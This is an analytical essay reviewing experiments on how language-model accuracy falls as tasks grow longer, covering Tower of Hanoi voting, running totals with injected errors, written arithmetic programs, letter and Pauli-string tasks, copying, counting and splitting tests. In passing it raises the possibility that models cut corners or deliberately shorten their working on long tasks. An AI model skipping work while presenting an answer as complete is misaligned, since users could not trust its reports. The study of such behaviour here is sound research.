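The fitted curve stays high for longer and then falls faster even with moves on the horizontal axis, so counting disks instead of moves doesn't explain the sharp drop in this task. A missing strategy can't explain it either, because the model was given the rule. Raju and Netrapalli attribute the drop to an accumulation of small random errors rather than a failure of reasoning. Their accuracy figures are consistent with that, but also with any other cause that makes moves less reliable in longer answers, including a tendency to cut corners when asked for many moves.

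The wording of the task also matters a good deal. DeepSeek-R1's fitted curve falls to 50% at about 37 moves in the relabelled version (own calculation), yet the same model completed all 255 moves of the standard puzzle in 18% of runs. Both versions count one disk move as one step, but the relabelled version adds a binary conversion and a look-up to each move. It also removes any help the model got from familiarity with the puzzle. Either change could account for the difference.

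### A million moves, one call at a time

Asking a model for one move at a time directly tests whether a single move gets harder when the puzzle is bigger. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) did this in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* with up to 20 disks, which require 1,048,575 moves. Each call to the model contained the rules, the simple alternating strategy, the current position and the previous move. The model returned the next move and the resulting position, which a program passed to a fresh call.

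The error rate for a single move hardly changed as disks were added. For GPT-4.1-mini, a small non-thinking OpenAI model from 2025, it was on the order of 1 in 1,000 when the response was short. Once a response ran past about 700 tokens, the error rate rose to about 10%. In one such response, the model tried to move disk 2 from underneath disk 1, then generated conflicting explanations of the result until it reached the token limit.

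At 1 error in 1,000, a run of a million moves would contain about a thousand errors. Meyerson and colleagues therefore sampled several answers for each move and accepted the first one to lead every other by three votes. If there is only one competing wrong answer, it wins a race to a lead of k votes with probability

(1 − p)^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k).

With p = 0.999 and k = 3, this is about one in a billion, which leaves a 0.1% chance of an error in the whole solution (own calculation). They also discarded responses that were too long or badly formatted. The system solved the 20-disk puzzle without a mistake.

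Most of these errors behave like slips, since voting corrects them and voting does not correct consistent bugs. Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues ran GPT-4.1-mini twice on the same 10,000 randomly chosen moves, and no move failed both times. If the errors came from a bug that always occurred at the same positions, at a rate of 1 in 1,000, about ten moves should have failed both times (own calculation).

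A few moves were much harder than the rest. In the full run, more moves had wrong answers in both of their first two samples than independent errors would produce, especially when the researchers kept overlong responses and repaired bad formatting. Move 10,241 needed 18 votes. Disk 13 was alone on the middle peg, and the third peg held a stack with disk 14 at the bottom and disk 2 on top. The right move was to put disk 2 on disk 13. Both wrong answers that Meyerson and colleagues print moved disk 13 onto the third peg instead. The model had read the list of disks from the wrong end and taken disk 14 for the top disk. Meyerson and colleagues see no apparent reason why some moves are so much harder, but this position may make the mistake more likely, because moving disk 13 onto disk 14 would be legal if disk 14 were on top.

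Asking for both the move and the new position also lets researchers distinguish a badly chosen move from a badly recorded one. *LEAD* (2026) uses this distinction in its own Hanoi tests. The two wrong answers at move 10,241 contained the same illegal move but different new positions, so they counted as different candidates and their votes were not combined.

The experiment gives a baseline for the long answers, though it doesn't show that a language model can keep going for a million moves, since a program kept the records and each call involved no more than one move. OpenAI's o3-mini took part in both studies. Its single-move error rate was lower than GPT-4.1-mini's, which can't have been much above 0.36% if a lead of three votes was enough for the reliability Meyerson and colleagues wanted. At 0.36% per move, o3-mini would solve 39% of eight-disk puzzles and 15% of nine-disk puzzles in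 one go (own calculations). In the tests by Shojaee and colleagues, thinking models began to collapse at seven or eight disks. This rough comparison suggests that moves are less reliable inside a long answer than on their own. In a long answer, the model has to keep track of the position itself, and its context is full of its own earlier moves, any of which may be wrong.

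## Running sums and written procedures, where the model is told every step

Giving models the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi didn't stop their accuracy from collapsing, but that algorithm is fairly intricate. Two later experiments use simpler procedures, a running total and a list of arithmetic instructions, and state every step in the prompt, so a missing plan can't explain the errors. Even so, neither experiment found the geometric decay that a constant slip rate would predict. Accuracy fell faster than that on the running total and much more slowly on the written instructions.

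### Keeping a running total

Sinha and colleagues, whose paper first appeared in September 2025, gave each model a dictionary of 100 five-letter English words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. On every turn the model received one word and had to reply with only the total so far, without showing any working. If "alarm" is 88, "coach" is −31, "doubt" is −64 and "cable" is −32, the correct replies are 88, 57, −7 and −39. A step here is one look-up and one addition.

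The main test used seven open-weight models from 2025 (four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 and three of Google's Gemma 3), with 100 runs each. All but the smallest model in each family got the first turn right every time. The best of them, Qwen3-32B, still fell below 50% within 15 turns, whereas a model with a constant per-step accuracy of 0.99 would take 69 turns to fall that far.

A constant error rate would have to be about 4.5% per turn to halve accuracy in 15 turns. At that rate, the chance of getting all of 100 first turns right is only about 1% (own calculations), so Qwen3-32B probably made fewer errors on the first turn than on later ones. Differences in difficulty among the runs can't explain this, because they would make the accuracy curve flatter.

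But the first turn is also easier, because the total starts at zero and the model only has to look up a number and repeat it. The 100% accuracy there is therefore a poor estimate of p for a full step. Later additions get slightly harder as the total drifts away from zero, typically to about 220 above or below it after 15 turns (own calculation). A better test would start the curve at the second turn and check whether log accuracy falls in a straight line from there.

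Formatting errors also count as failures. The model had to put its total between answer tags, and Sinha and colleagues report that around 10% of outputs broke this format. Qwen3-8B did worse, often writing a sum such as "39 + 51 = 90" inside the tags instead of just the total. They conclude that formatting was not the main source of error. However, its effect depends on how the failures were spread. If a random tenth of replies broke the format, only 21% of runs would get through 15 turns without a formatting error, but if the same tenth of runs produced all the badly formatted replies, 90% would (own calculation).

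### Turn accuracy and task accuracy

Sinha and colleagues measure accuracy in two ways. Task accuracy is the share of runs with no mistake up to a given turn. Turn accuracy is the share of runs in which the model updates its total correctly on that turn, even if the previous total was wrong. If the model replies 47 instead of 57 to "coach" on the second turn, −17 is still a correct update for "doubt" on the next turn, because 47 − 64 = −17. The run fails on task accuracy from the second turn on, but only the second turn counts against turn accuracy.

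Under the constant-slip model, turn accuracy stays level at p while task accuracy falls as p^n. In the experiment, turn accuracy fell steadily, which Sinha and colleagues took as evidence against a constant error rate. They proposed that the language model might get worse as the conversation gets longer, whatever it contains, or that it might become more likely to err because its own earlier errors are in its context. They call the second effect self-conditioning.

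Self-conditioning can lower turn accuracy but not task accuracy, because it starts only after a run's first error, when the run has already failed. Suppose a model gets 2% of turns wrong while its history is clean and 10% wrong after any mistake. Turn accuracy falls from 98% on the first turn to 93% on the fiftieth, but task accuracy after n turns is 0.98^n, which is 36% after 50 turns (own calculation). A plot of log task accuracy against the number of turns is therefore a straight line, even though the errors are strongly dependent.

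The short runs of Qwen3-32B must therefore have another cause. Turn accuracy also counts runs that have already gone wrong, so it can fall even if the step error rate (the chance of an error at a step, given none before) isn't rising.

### Histories with injected or removed errors

To separate the two causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced a model's earlier replies with artificial ones. In some histories every total was right, and in others a chosen share of the totals was wrong. They then measured turn accuracy at turn 100.

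With an error-free history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so the length of the conversation alone reduced it somewhat. Accuracy fell further as the share of injected errors rose. The experimenters chose these errors, so the further drop can't be explained just by harder runs containing more mistakes. Their explanation is that models are trained to predict the most likely continuation of a text, and after a series of wrong totals, another wrong total is a likely continuation.

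Accuracy at turn 100 on an error-free history rose with model size, and was nearly perfect for three models with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B-Instruct-2507). All three were still less accurate when the history contained errors, and larger models were, if anything, more sensitive to those errors.

With error-free histories, every run reaches turn 100 without an earlier mistake, so the failures there directly estimate the step error rate used in the constant-slip model. This rate seems to have stayed low over 100 turns for the three largest models, as geometric decay requires, but it rose for the smaller ones. Sinha and colleagues could multiply the error-free accuracies for turns 1 to 15 and check whether the product matches Qwen3-32B's task accuracy. A mismatch would suggest that the artificial histories differ from the model's own in some way other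 than their errors.

Turn accuracy counts a turn as wrong if the model corrects an earlier mistake by returning to the true total, because the new total doesn't follow from the wrong one before it. Such corrections could in principle look like self-conditioning, but they are unlikely at turn 100 in models that can't write any working, since finding the true total would mean adding up a hundred values at once.

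### Look-up, addition and keeping the total

A model that is told the procedure can still have a bug in how it carries it out. If it always misread the value of one of the 100 words, each turn would have a 1% chance of including that word, and the accuracy curve would look just like the curve for a 1% slip rate (own calculation).

A separate test makes this bug unlikely. When Sinha and colleagues asked models only to look up words, or only to add two unrelated numbers, accuracy stayed nearly perfect over many turns. When the models received a number directly and had to add it to their own running total, accuracy declined slowly, and it declined much faster in the full task. The errors therefore come mainly from combining a look-up with an update to the total. By the product rule, two nearly perfect operations should give a nearly perfect combined step. They didn't, so each operation must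 become less reliable when the model has to do both at once.

Majority voting gives some evidence that the errors are not random. For Gemma 3 12B, Sinha and colleagues sampled several replies on each turn and kept the most common one, which improved accuracy only slightly. If each reply had an independent 5% chance of being wrong, a majority of nine replies would be wrong only about once in 30,000 turns (own calculation).

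So the wrong total must often have been the model's most likely answer on that turn. In the Tower of Hanoi, voting removed almost all of GPT-4.1-mini's errors, so the two tasks seem to produce different kinds of mistake. Sinha and colleagues also found much the same accuracy curves at temperature 0. By this test, most of Gemma's errors don't behave like slips. Certain combinations of word, value and total may be hard for this model for reasons that look arbitrary from outside, so the errors needn't come from a bug that is simple to describe.

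Removing all but the most recent turns from the context let the model continue for longer, and keeping fewer turns helped more. Sinha and colleagues present this as a way to reduce self-conditioning, but it also shortens the context, so the result doesn't separate the two effects. The method also wouldn't work in a task that needs values from much earlier turns.

They also told models to check the previous total before each update and to add up the whole history again if necessary. Gemma 3 models that wrote out their reasoning improved at first, but the checks used up their context sooner, and accuracy then collapsed more sharply. Thinking versions of Qwen3 hardly improved and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking.

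### Several steps in one turn

When Sinha and colleagues gave models two words per turn and still allowed no working, Qwen3-32B, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 all failed. A constant slip rate doesn't explain this result either, because a model that gets 99% of single steps right should get 98% of double steps right. The models had nowhere to write the intermediate total, and it seems they couldn't reliably add three numbers without writing it down. Some of the Qwen3 failures were again attempts to do the sum inside the answer tags.

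Written reasoning removed this obstacle. Sinha and colleagues measured how many words each model could add up in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. DeepSeek-R1 managed about 200, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 over 2,100 (one version of the paper says only that GPT-5 passed 1,000). If these models slipped at a constant rate, DeepSeek-R1 would make about one error in 900 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet one in 1,900 and GPT-5 one in 9,800 (own calculations).

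These rates are rough because each frontier model had only 20 to 50 runs. Even with 50 runs, 40 correct answers are compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from 67% to 89%. If accuracy falls geometrically with length, it reaches 67% at more than three times the length at which it reaches 89% (own calculation). A single threshold per model also doesn't determine the shape of the curve, so GPT-5's accuracy might decline gradually up to 2,100 words, or stay at 100% and then drop.

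A model may not need to add a list of numbers in order, since it can add them in groups. Sinha and colleagues therefore repeated the test with a chain of two-by-two matrices, which is believed to be harder to multiply in parallel. The pattern was the same. Even the largest models failed to multiply two matrices without written reasoning, but they multiplied many more with it.

Thinking also changed how Qwen3 responded to errors in its history. With thinking on, accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same whatever share of the earlier totals was wrong, up to all of them. The original abstract says that thinking models "do not self-condition", while the ICLR 2026 conference version says that thinking "mitigates" the effect. The milder wording fits the evidence better, because this test covered only one model family.

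The improvement has two plausible explanations. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for getting the right answer, which may weaken its tendency to continue whatever pattern it sees. Sinha and colleagues also deleted each turn's reasoning before the next turn, so the model started reasoning from scratch. When they read the reasoning, they found it didn't refer back to earlier turns. Ordinary chain-of-thought prompting did not help Gemma 3 in the same way. Its accuracy still fell when the history contained flawed reasoning generated by a program, although such histories are hard to build without introducing contradictions.

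How the steps were grouped into turns also mattered. With the total number of steps fixed, the constant-slip model predicts the same accuracy for many short turns as for a few long ones. But Qwen3-32B did worse with many short turns, and Gemma 3 12B did best at either extreme and badly in between. No single p per step can describe either model, so an estimate from one format shouldn't be applied to another.

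Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in more realistic agent tasks by reading annotated records of failed runs. They estimate that something similar occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, 33% on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and 48% on ALFWorld, a simulated household. The records show agents repeating earlier mistakes, but an agent with a bug would also do that. Only editing the history can show whether the earlier mistake caused the later one, and they did not do this for these tasks.

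### Written procedures of 5 to 95 steps

In May 2026, Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, gave models a written program and two numbers, x and y. One of their five-step programs sets S1 = x and S2 = y, and then continues:

- S3 = S1 + S2
- S4 = S3 − S2
- S5 = S4 / S2
- S6 = S5 × S3
- S7 = S6 − S4

Each line is a step, and the model has to return S7. With x = 6 and y = 3, the values from S3 to S7 are 9, 6, 2, 18 and 12.

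The programs ranged from 5 to 95 steps in increments of 10. Some used a single operation, and others mixed all four. The researchers also varied the look-back, which is how many steps back an earlier result may come from. With a look-back of 1, each step uses the result just before it, and with a look-back of 7, it may use any of the previous seven.

Each model attempted 5,500 problems at each length, 100 from each of 55 problem sets. The 15 models ranged from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a very small thinking model, to DeepSeek-V3.2, with 685 billion parameters. An answer counted as correct if the first number the model put between answer tags was right to three decimal places.

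Mean accuracy fell from 63% at 5 steps to 20% at 95 steps. (An earlier version of the paper, with 14 models, gives 61% and 20%.) If a single slip rate explained the 63%, per-step accuracy would be 91.2% and accuracy at 95 steps would be 0.015%. Over all 15 models, that would be about 13 correct answers in 82,500, but the models gave about 16,500 correct answers (own calculations).

### How averaging flattens the curve

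Accuracy at 95 steps was more than a thousand times the prediction. This could happen even if the models never recovered from errors or took shortcuts, because averaging over unequal models flattens the accuracy curve, just as averaging over unequal problems does. Suppose half the models have a per-step accuracy of 0.99, the other half have 0.80, and all of them follow the constant-slip model exactly. The table compares their average accuracy with a single curve that starts at 63% (own calculations).

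| Steps | Models at 0.99 | Models at 0.80 | Average | One p fitted at 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 33% | 64% | 63% |
| 15 | 86% | 4% | 45% | 25% |
| 35 | 70% | 0.04% | 35% | 4% |
| 55 | 58% | under 0.001% | 29% | 0.6% |
| 95 | 38% | under 0.001% | 19% | 0.015% |

The average is close to the published figures at both ends. The weak models lose most of their accuracy within 15 steps, so after that the average is about half the strong models' accuracy. Between 5 and 15 steps, the average falls as if the slip rate were 3.5% per step, and near the end it falls at the strong models' rate of 1% per step (own calculation).

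The two values of p are an illustration, and many other mixtures would fit two points equally well. Individual models' accuracies are a stricter test. Averaged over all ten lengths, they ranged from 1.5% to about 60%. The strong half in the illustration would average 63%, slightly better than any real model, and the weak half would average just under 4%.

If the best model's accuracy fell geometrically, its average of 60% would correspond to p = 0.989, with 95% accuracy at 5 steps and 34% at 95. If six of the 15 models scored zero at 95 steps, the other nine would all have to match the best model for the mean there to reach 20%. Those six could then average only about 16% at 5 steps without pushing the mean there above 63% (own calculations). So differences between models can explain the flat curve on their own only if most models are close to the best and the rest are very poor.

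The curves Panda and colleagues plot for individual models partly fit this picture. Two models score poorly at every length, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model drops sharply by 25 steps on every type of program. Several stronger ones decline gradually. But accuracy can also differ greatly between program types within a single model. As programs get longer, several models stay highly accurate on addition-only and subtraction-only programs but become less accurate on multiplication, division and mixed programs. These models' overall curves are therefore also averages of flat and steep curves.

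Addition-only and subtraction-only programs make up 10 of the 55 sets. A model that solved all of these and no others would score 18% at any length (own calculation), close to the 20% the models averaged at 95 steps. Not every model solved all of them, but these easy sets probably account for much of the accuracy that remains at 95 steps.

Addition-only programs may be easy because a model doesn't have to carry out every step. With a look-back of 1, each step adds y again, so the result after 95 steps is x + 95y. A model that uses this formula needs only one multiplication and one addition. Multiplication-only programs become harder with length because the numbers grow. If x and y are between 10 and 100, the product after 95 steps has roughly 100 to 190 digits (own calculation), so a late step takes far more work than an early one. Panda and colleagues found that the size of the answer didn't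 explain the overall decline in accuracy, but that it mattered more for multiplication and division.

Some individual curves also bend the other way. Magistral-Small-2509, a 24-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral, stays accurate on addition and subtraction up to about 75 steps and then declines noticeably. Averaging over unequal problems can't produce such a bend. The model may start to skip steps or lose its place. The bend doesn't show in the average over all models.

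The effect of look-back is also hard to judge from averages. In the earlier version of the paper, accuracy was about 18 percentage points lower with a look-back of 7 than with a look-back of 1. Reaching further back probably makes a step harder. But only the sets with a look-back of 1 include single-operation programs, so if the comparison covers all of those sets, the easy additions and subtractions account for part of the gap. A longer look-back can also make some steps unnecessary, because a program may calculate a value that no later step uses, and an error in that value would not affect the result.

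### Missing, premature and shortened answers

Some failures were outputs with no tagged answer, rather than arithmetic errors. In these, the model repeated the instructions, drifted into unrelated text or never finished. These failures were common in several of the weaker models and became somewhat more common as programs got longer, even in stronger models.

Missing answers can distort the curve much as averaging does, although they aren't slips in individual steps. Suppose a model fails to give a usable answer to a third of the problems, whatever their length, and otherwise has a per-step accuracy of 0.987. Its accuracy would be about 63% at 5 steps and 20% at 95, the same as the published means (own calculation). The log plot would be a straight line, but it would start at 67% instead of 100%. Fitting a single p to the result at 5 steps treats all the missing answers as slips, which greatly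 overstates the slip rate. At 15 steps, accuracy would be 55% under this explanation and 45% in the two-group illustration, so the middle of the curve could help to tell them apart.

Other outputs gave an answer too early. Panda and colleagues recorded where the first tagged answer appeared in the output, and suggest that an early answer may be a guess or a shortcut. Some models later corrected an early answer. Scoring the first answer counts these cases as failures, although they are recoveries under the definitions used here. Qwen3-4B-Thinking and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b often answered early but were still among the more accurate models.

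The most common problem on long programs was a trace with too few steps. In the earlier version of the paper, the share of outputs with the right number of steps fell from 71% to 47% between 5 and 95 steps, and the share with too few rose from 24% to 51%. These figures only partly support Panda and colleagues' conclusion that errors on long programs come mainly from incomplete execution rather than wrong arithmetic. About 80% of answers were wrong at 95 steps, so even if every shortened trace led to a wrong answer, about 29% of outputs would have failed for another reason (own calculation, assuming both percentages cover the same outputs).

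A shortened trace may not be an error. Almost a quarter of outputs had too few steps when the program had only five, and it's hard to believe that models lost their place that often in five lines. They may have combined two operations or done one without writing it down. The instructions also discouraged showing steps. An earlier prompt told the model to output nothing but the final result. A later one asked for every intermediate value but also said that the output must contain only the tagged answer, which, taken literally, rules out showing any steps.

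A model that leaves out a single line in the middle of a long trace could have lost its place, as a person might when copying a page. Stopping after 40 lines of a 95-line program is different, particularly if the same model always finishes 45-line programs. The chance of failure then depends on how much work remains, so a constant rate per step can't describe it. To distinguish the two, Panda and colleagues would need to record which line was missing first. Slips would be spread over the whole program, as the constant-slip model predicts, whereas deliberate shortening would probably leave the early lines intact and cut the later ones.

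Wrong arithmetic in a complete trace is the kind of error most likely to be a slip, but these data can't confirm that it was random. The researchers used temperature 0 or a low temperature wherever a model allowed it, so rerunning the problems would show little about which mistakes were random.

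## One operation repeated along a string

In a running total or a written program, most steps use an earlier result, so a wrong value can spread. In *A Quantitative Study via Repetitive Deterministic Prediction Tasks*, which first appeared in November 2025, Hou and five colleagues asked whether accuracy decays geometrically when a model repeats one operation N times along a string. They included a task in which a wrong value can't spread.

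### Letters, digits and Pauli strings

The first task is to replace every letter of a string using a fixed rule that cycles through an alphabet. With four letters, for example, A becomes B, B becomes C, C becomes D and D becomes A, so ADCB becomes BADC. Replacing one letter counts as one step. The alphabets had 4, 9, 13 or 26 letters.

The second task is integer addition, where each step adds one column of digits, plus any carry from the column to its right.

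The third is to multiply Pauli strings, which physicists use to describe operations on quantum bits. Each position holds one of the symbols I, X, Y and Z. Multiplying by I changes nothing, and X, Y or Z times itself gives I. For the rest, X × Y = iZ, Y × Z = iX and Z × X = iY, where i is the square root of −1, and reversing the order turns i into −i. To multiply XY by YZ, we multiply the first symbols to get X × Y = iZ and the second to get Y × Z = iX. Since i × i = −1, the answer is −ZX.

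Each position in the string is one step. The symbol at each position depends only on the two symbols above it, but the model also has to track the running product of the factors, which is always 1, i, −1 or −i. Hou and colleagues therefore scored these problems twice, once requiring the right overall factor and once ignoring it.

They tested five models from 2025, using between 2,860 and 24,830 problems for each accuracy curve. Most of the experiments described so far used far fewer. The table gives the half-length, which is the length at which accuracy falls to 50% according to the law they fitted.

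| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude 4 Sonnet | Grok 4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters, alphabet of 4 | 12 | 7 | – | – | – |
| Letters, alphabet of 9 | 17 | 10 | – | – | – |
| Letters, alphabet of 13 | 21 | 10 | 16 | 55 | 167 |
| Letters, alphabet of 26 | 19 | 10 | – | – | – |
| Addition | 344 | 79 | 244 | 73 | – |
| Pauli strings, factor required | 89 | 32 | – | – | – |
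| Pauli strings, factor ignored | 104 | 41 | – | – | – |

Gemini 2.5 Pro got half of its additions right at 344 digits, but it got half of its letter strings right at only about 20 letters. Adding a column with a carry is surely more work than replacing a letter, so the difficulty of a single operation can't determine the half-length.

### Steeper than geometric on every curve

One of their measures of steepness, which doesn't depend on any particular formula, is the difference between the lengths at which accuracy is 80% and 20%, divided by the half-length. Under the constant-slip model this ratio is ln 4 / ln 2 = 2, whatever the slip rate (own calculation). The measured ratios ranged from 0.61 to 1.55, with standard errors of about 0.04, so accuracy fell faster than geometrically on all 19 curves.

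Neither unequal difficulty nor differences between batches of problems can explain this, because a mixture of easy and hard problems gives a ratio above 2. Problems in the same batch did tend to succeed or fail together, especially with Pauli strings, where the data were only as informative as about a fifth as many independent trials. Hou and colleagues widened their error bars to account for this.

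The letter task is the most informative of the three because each replacement depends only on the letter and the rule. A mistake on the tenth letter leaves no wrong value to carry forward to the thirtieth, so the steep drop can't come from passing on a wrong intermediate result. The Pauli strings confirm this. When the overall factor is left out of the score, nothing has to pass from one position to the next, yet the half-length rises only from 89 to 104 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 32 to 41 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and both curves are still too steep to be geometric.

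Independent errors in the running factor should, if anything, flatten the curve, because a second error can cancel the first, but the measured curves steepen. If each update has a 1% chance of error and all three wrong factors are equally likely, the factor is right 45% of the time after 100 updates, compared with 37% if errors never cancelled (own calculation).

### The double-exponential law

Hou and colleagues fitted their curves with the law

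accuracy = exp(−b × N × a^(N−1)).

The parameter b is close to the error rate for a one-step string. If a = 1, the law becomes exp(−bN), which is geometric decay with p = exp(−b). If a is greater than 1, each step in a string of length N behaves as if its error rate were b × a^(N−1), so adding a letter multiplies the error rate of every step by a.

The table shows this for b = 0.0001 and a = 1.1, next to a constant-slip curve with the same half-length of 52 steps (own calculations).

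| Length N | Error rate per step | Accuracy under the law | Constant slip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.02% | 99.8% | 88% |
| 30 | 0.16% | 95% | 67% |
| 50 | 1.1% | 59% | 52% |
| 60 | 2.8% | 19% | 45% |
| 80 | 19% | under 0.001% | 35% |

With the same b but a = 1, accuracy at 80 steps would still be 99.2%. With the original a, a model would solve almost all ten-step problems but fail most eighty-step ones.

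This example is steeper than any curve in the study. At twice the half-length, the steepest measured curve has an accuracy below 0.001% according to its fit, and the shallowest has 18%, compared with 25% for a constant slip rate (own calculations). The steepest curve is clearly a cliff, but a study with 40 trials per length could easily miss the moderate bend in the shallowest.

The data support the bend much better than the formula. The original abstract described a "double exponential drop", but a later revision compares the law with three other two-parameter formulas, using a score that rewards a close fit. A stretched exponential, exp(−(N/N₀)^γ), scored best on 14 of the 19 curves, and the double-exponential law on only three. The comparison leaves out Raju and Netrapalli's rival formula, in which accuracy on long tasks falls off as a power of the length. All four formulas that Hou and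 colleagues tried give nearly the same half-length, so the figures in the first table don't depend much on which one is used. The widest range is for GPT-5, from 148 to 167 letters.

They read the bend as evidence that errors are correlated along the output. The fits rule out a constant error rate, but not independent errors. Errors could be independent within every string and still produce the law exactly if the error rate is higher in longer strings. Errors that lead to further errors can't explain the drop either, because a string has already failed at its first error.

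So the chance of a first error must rise, either throughout a longer string or only in its later part. The law is consistent with both, but the position of the first wrong letter would distinguish them.

### Losing the place in the string

A person who copies out a long row of letters, replacing each one according to a rule, will probably know the rule perfectly and still skip a letter or do one twice. A language model could fail in the same way, because it has to find the thirtieth letter before replacing it.

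A model working along a string can find the next letter by its position, or by looking for the last few letters it handled and continuing from there. The second method can fail when those letters occur more than once. In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) suspected that models rely on this method, and tested them on plain copying, which requires no calculation. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all failed to reproduce many strings made up of two symbols, even though the strings fitted easily into their contexts.

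In a further test, the researchers repeated a block of 4 to 10 symbols until the string was 1,000 symbols long, then flipped some symbols at random. Every string took the same number of steps to copy, but the models were less accurate on strings with more intact repeats.

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Under Repetition*, found the same contrast in a purer form. Frontier models copied random letters almost perfectly, but on long runs of one letter they often stopped early or kept going far past the end. Every letter in such a run is the same, so the model can only get its position wrong.

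Both groups also trained small transformers with a better way of representing position, which mostly removed the problem. Wen and colleagues gave each token a row and a column number, so that the letter to copy is always in the same column of an earlier row. A one-layer model with this change copied perfectly at up to 1,000 times its training length. Guo and colleagues used counters that repeat every 5, 7, 11 and 13 positions. Because these periods are prime, the counters together give each position a distinct combination up to 5,005, the product of the four periods. Their model copied almost perfectly up to that length, and on random strings its accuracy dropped sharply just beyond it. The drop comes from a limit on what the model can represent, not from random slips.

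The same thing might explain the letter task. The number of pairs of places that a model might confuse grows roughly with the square of the string's length. If each pair has a small fixed chance of misleading the model, log accuracy falls with N², and the ratio that is 2 for geometric decay becomes 0.96 (own calculation), well inside the measured range. Accuracy should also be lower with small alphabets, because the same letters recur more often. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the half-length does rise from 12 to 21 as the alphabet grows from 4 letters to 13.

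It doesn't rise any further at 26 letters, though, and repeats are rare there. If the letters are random, only about one 19-letter string in five contains the same pair of neighbouring letters twice (own calculation), but Gemini 2.5 Pro got half the strings wrong. Guo and colleagues' result for random strings also fits this explanation poorly, although their models were newer and only had to copy. Confusion between similar stretches can therefore explain at most part of the drop in the letter task.

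Models may also lose their place in a string with no confusing stretches, because their internal count stops working beyond some length. *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability* (Dai and Fan, May 2026) tested more than 100 model variants on counting how many times a symbol occurred in a list such as "a, a, a, a". The typical model was exact up to some limit and then suddenly guessed round numbers such as 500 or 1,000. Gemma 3 27B made its first error at 27 items and soon answered 60, whatever the true number. Dai and Fan found activity inside the model that varied linearly with the count until the point where its answers went wrong. When they replaced this activity with activity from a list of a different length, the answer changed, so the model was using it.

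Their experiments with divided attention may help explain why replacing letters fails at lengths where copying succeeds. GPT-5.4 mini counted much less accurately when it had to answer a reasoning or coding question at the same time, and irrelevant code of the same length reduced its accuracy less. Keeping one's place and applying a rule may interfere with each other in a similar way. But the limits may differ, because a model that replaces letters can consult what it has already written, while a model that counts has to give a single number.

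The wrong answers in the letter task could settle much of this. If the model misapplies the rule once, its answer has the right length but one wrong letter. If it skips a letter, its answer is one letter short, and every later letter is correct but one place too early. Comparing answers position by position would count that one skip as dozens of errors.

### The splitting test

If the error rate really depends on the length of the string, shorter strings should be safer even when the total amount of work stays the same. Suppose we cut a problem of length N into k pieces and give the model each piece in a separate prompt. Under the constant-slip model, the chance that all the pieces come out right is

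(p^(N/k))^k = p^N,

exactly the chance for one long run. Any gain from splitting therefore counts against a constant rate, and we don't have to fit a curve to see it.

Under the double-exponential law, splitting N steps into k equal runs changes the accuracy to exp(−b × N × a^(N/k−1)). In the worked example, one run of 60 steps succeeds 19% of the time, but two runs of 30 both succeed 91% of the time, and three runs of 20 all succeed 96% of the time (own calculations).

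Variation between runs also biases the test against splitting, so it can't explain a gain from splitting. Suppose half of all runs are flawless and the other half fail, regardless of length. One long run then succeeds 50% of the time, while two separate runs both succeed only 25% of the time.

Hou and colleagues ran the test on Pauli strings, which can be cut anywhere without changing the symbols in the answer. They had the model divide the problem, multiply the pieces in separate prompts and combine the results. They read the half-lengths in the table directly from the data, so the values for a single run differ slightly from the fitted ones above.

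| Model and score | One run | Two pieces | Three pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, factor required | 80 | 136 | 155 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, factor ignored | 94 | over 160 | over 160 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, factor ignored | 39 | 71 | 77 |

A constant slip rate would keep the values in each row the same, but cutting the string in two extended the half-length by a factor of 1.7 or 1.8. Hou and colleagues describe the gain as comparable to k, but cutting the string in three raised the factor only to about 1.9 or 2.0. This shortfall is not very surprising, because once the pieces are short enough that errors are fairly unlikely, cutting them further helps little.

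Splitting introduces errors of its own, which they measured from the same records. Gemini 2.5 Pro divided the strings faithfully in 99% of problems, and when all its pieces were right, it combined them correctly more than 99% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash divided 98% of problems faithfully into two pieces but only 76% into three. When its pieces were right, it combined them correctly 82% of the time for two and 76% for three. Nearly all the combining errors came from multiplying the factors, since both models combined correct pieces without error when the score ignored the factor. When the factor was required, Flash's accuracy had no high plateau after splitting, so the extra work cancelled much of the benefit for that model.

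The fitted law predicted the gains only roughly. With the factor required, Gemini 2.5 Pro got all its pieces right 3% to 6% more often than the law predicted, while Gemini 2.5 Flash did so 25% to 31% less often.

Single moves in the Tower of Hanoi also seemed more reliable in separate prompts than inside a long answer. Neither experiment identifies what goes wrong in the long answer. Splitting the task into separate prompts would help whether the model loses its place, cuts its working short, is distracted by its own output or has a bug that only long strings trigger.

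Letter replacement would be an even better task for this test. It has no factors to combine, so the pieces only need to be written one after another, and its half-lengths are short enough to test many lengths with little compute. Hou and colleagues name it as a next step.

### A magnet as a model of the errors

To explain the cliff, Hou and colleagues borrowed a model from physics. A spin glass is a disordered magnet in which every atom points up or down, and each pair of atoms prefers, at random, to point the same way or opposite ways. In their version, s_i is +1 if position i of the answer is right and −1 if it is wrong. Each pattern of right and wrong positions has an energy

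E = −(sum over all pairs of J_ij × s_i × s_j) − h × (sum over all positions of s_i),

and its probability is proportional to e^(−E). The number h represents the pull of the prompt towards right answers. The couplings J_ij are random numbers with mean zero and standard deviation J₀. A positive coupling makes two positions tend to be right or wrong together, and a negative one makes them tend to differ.

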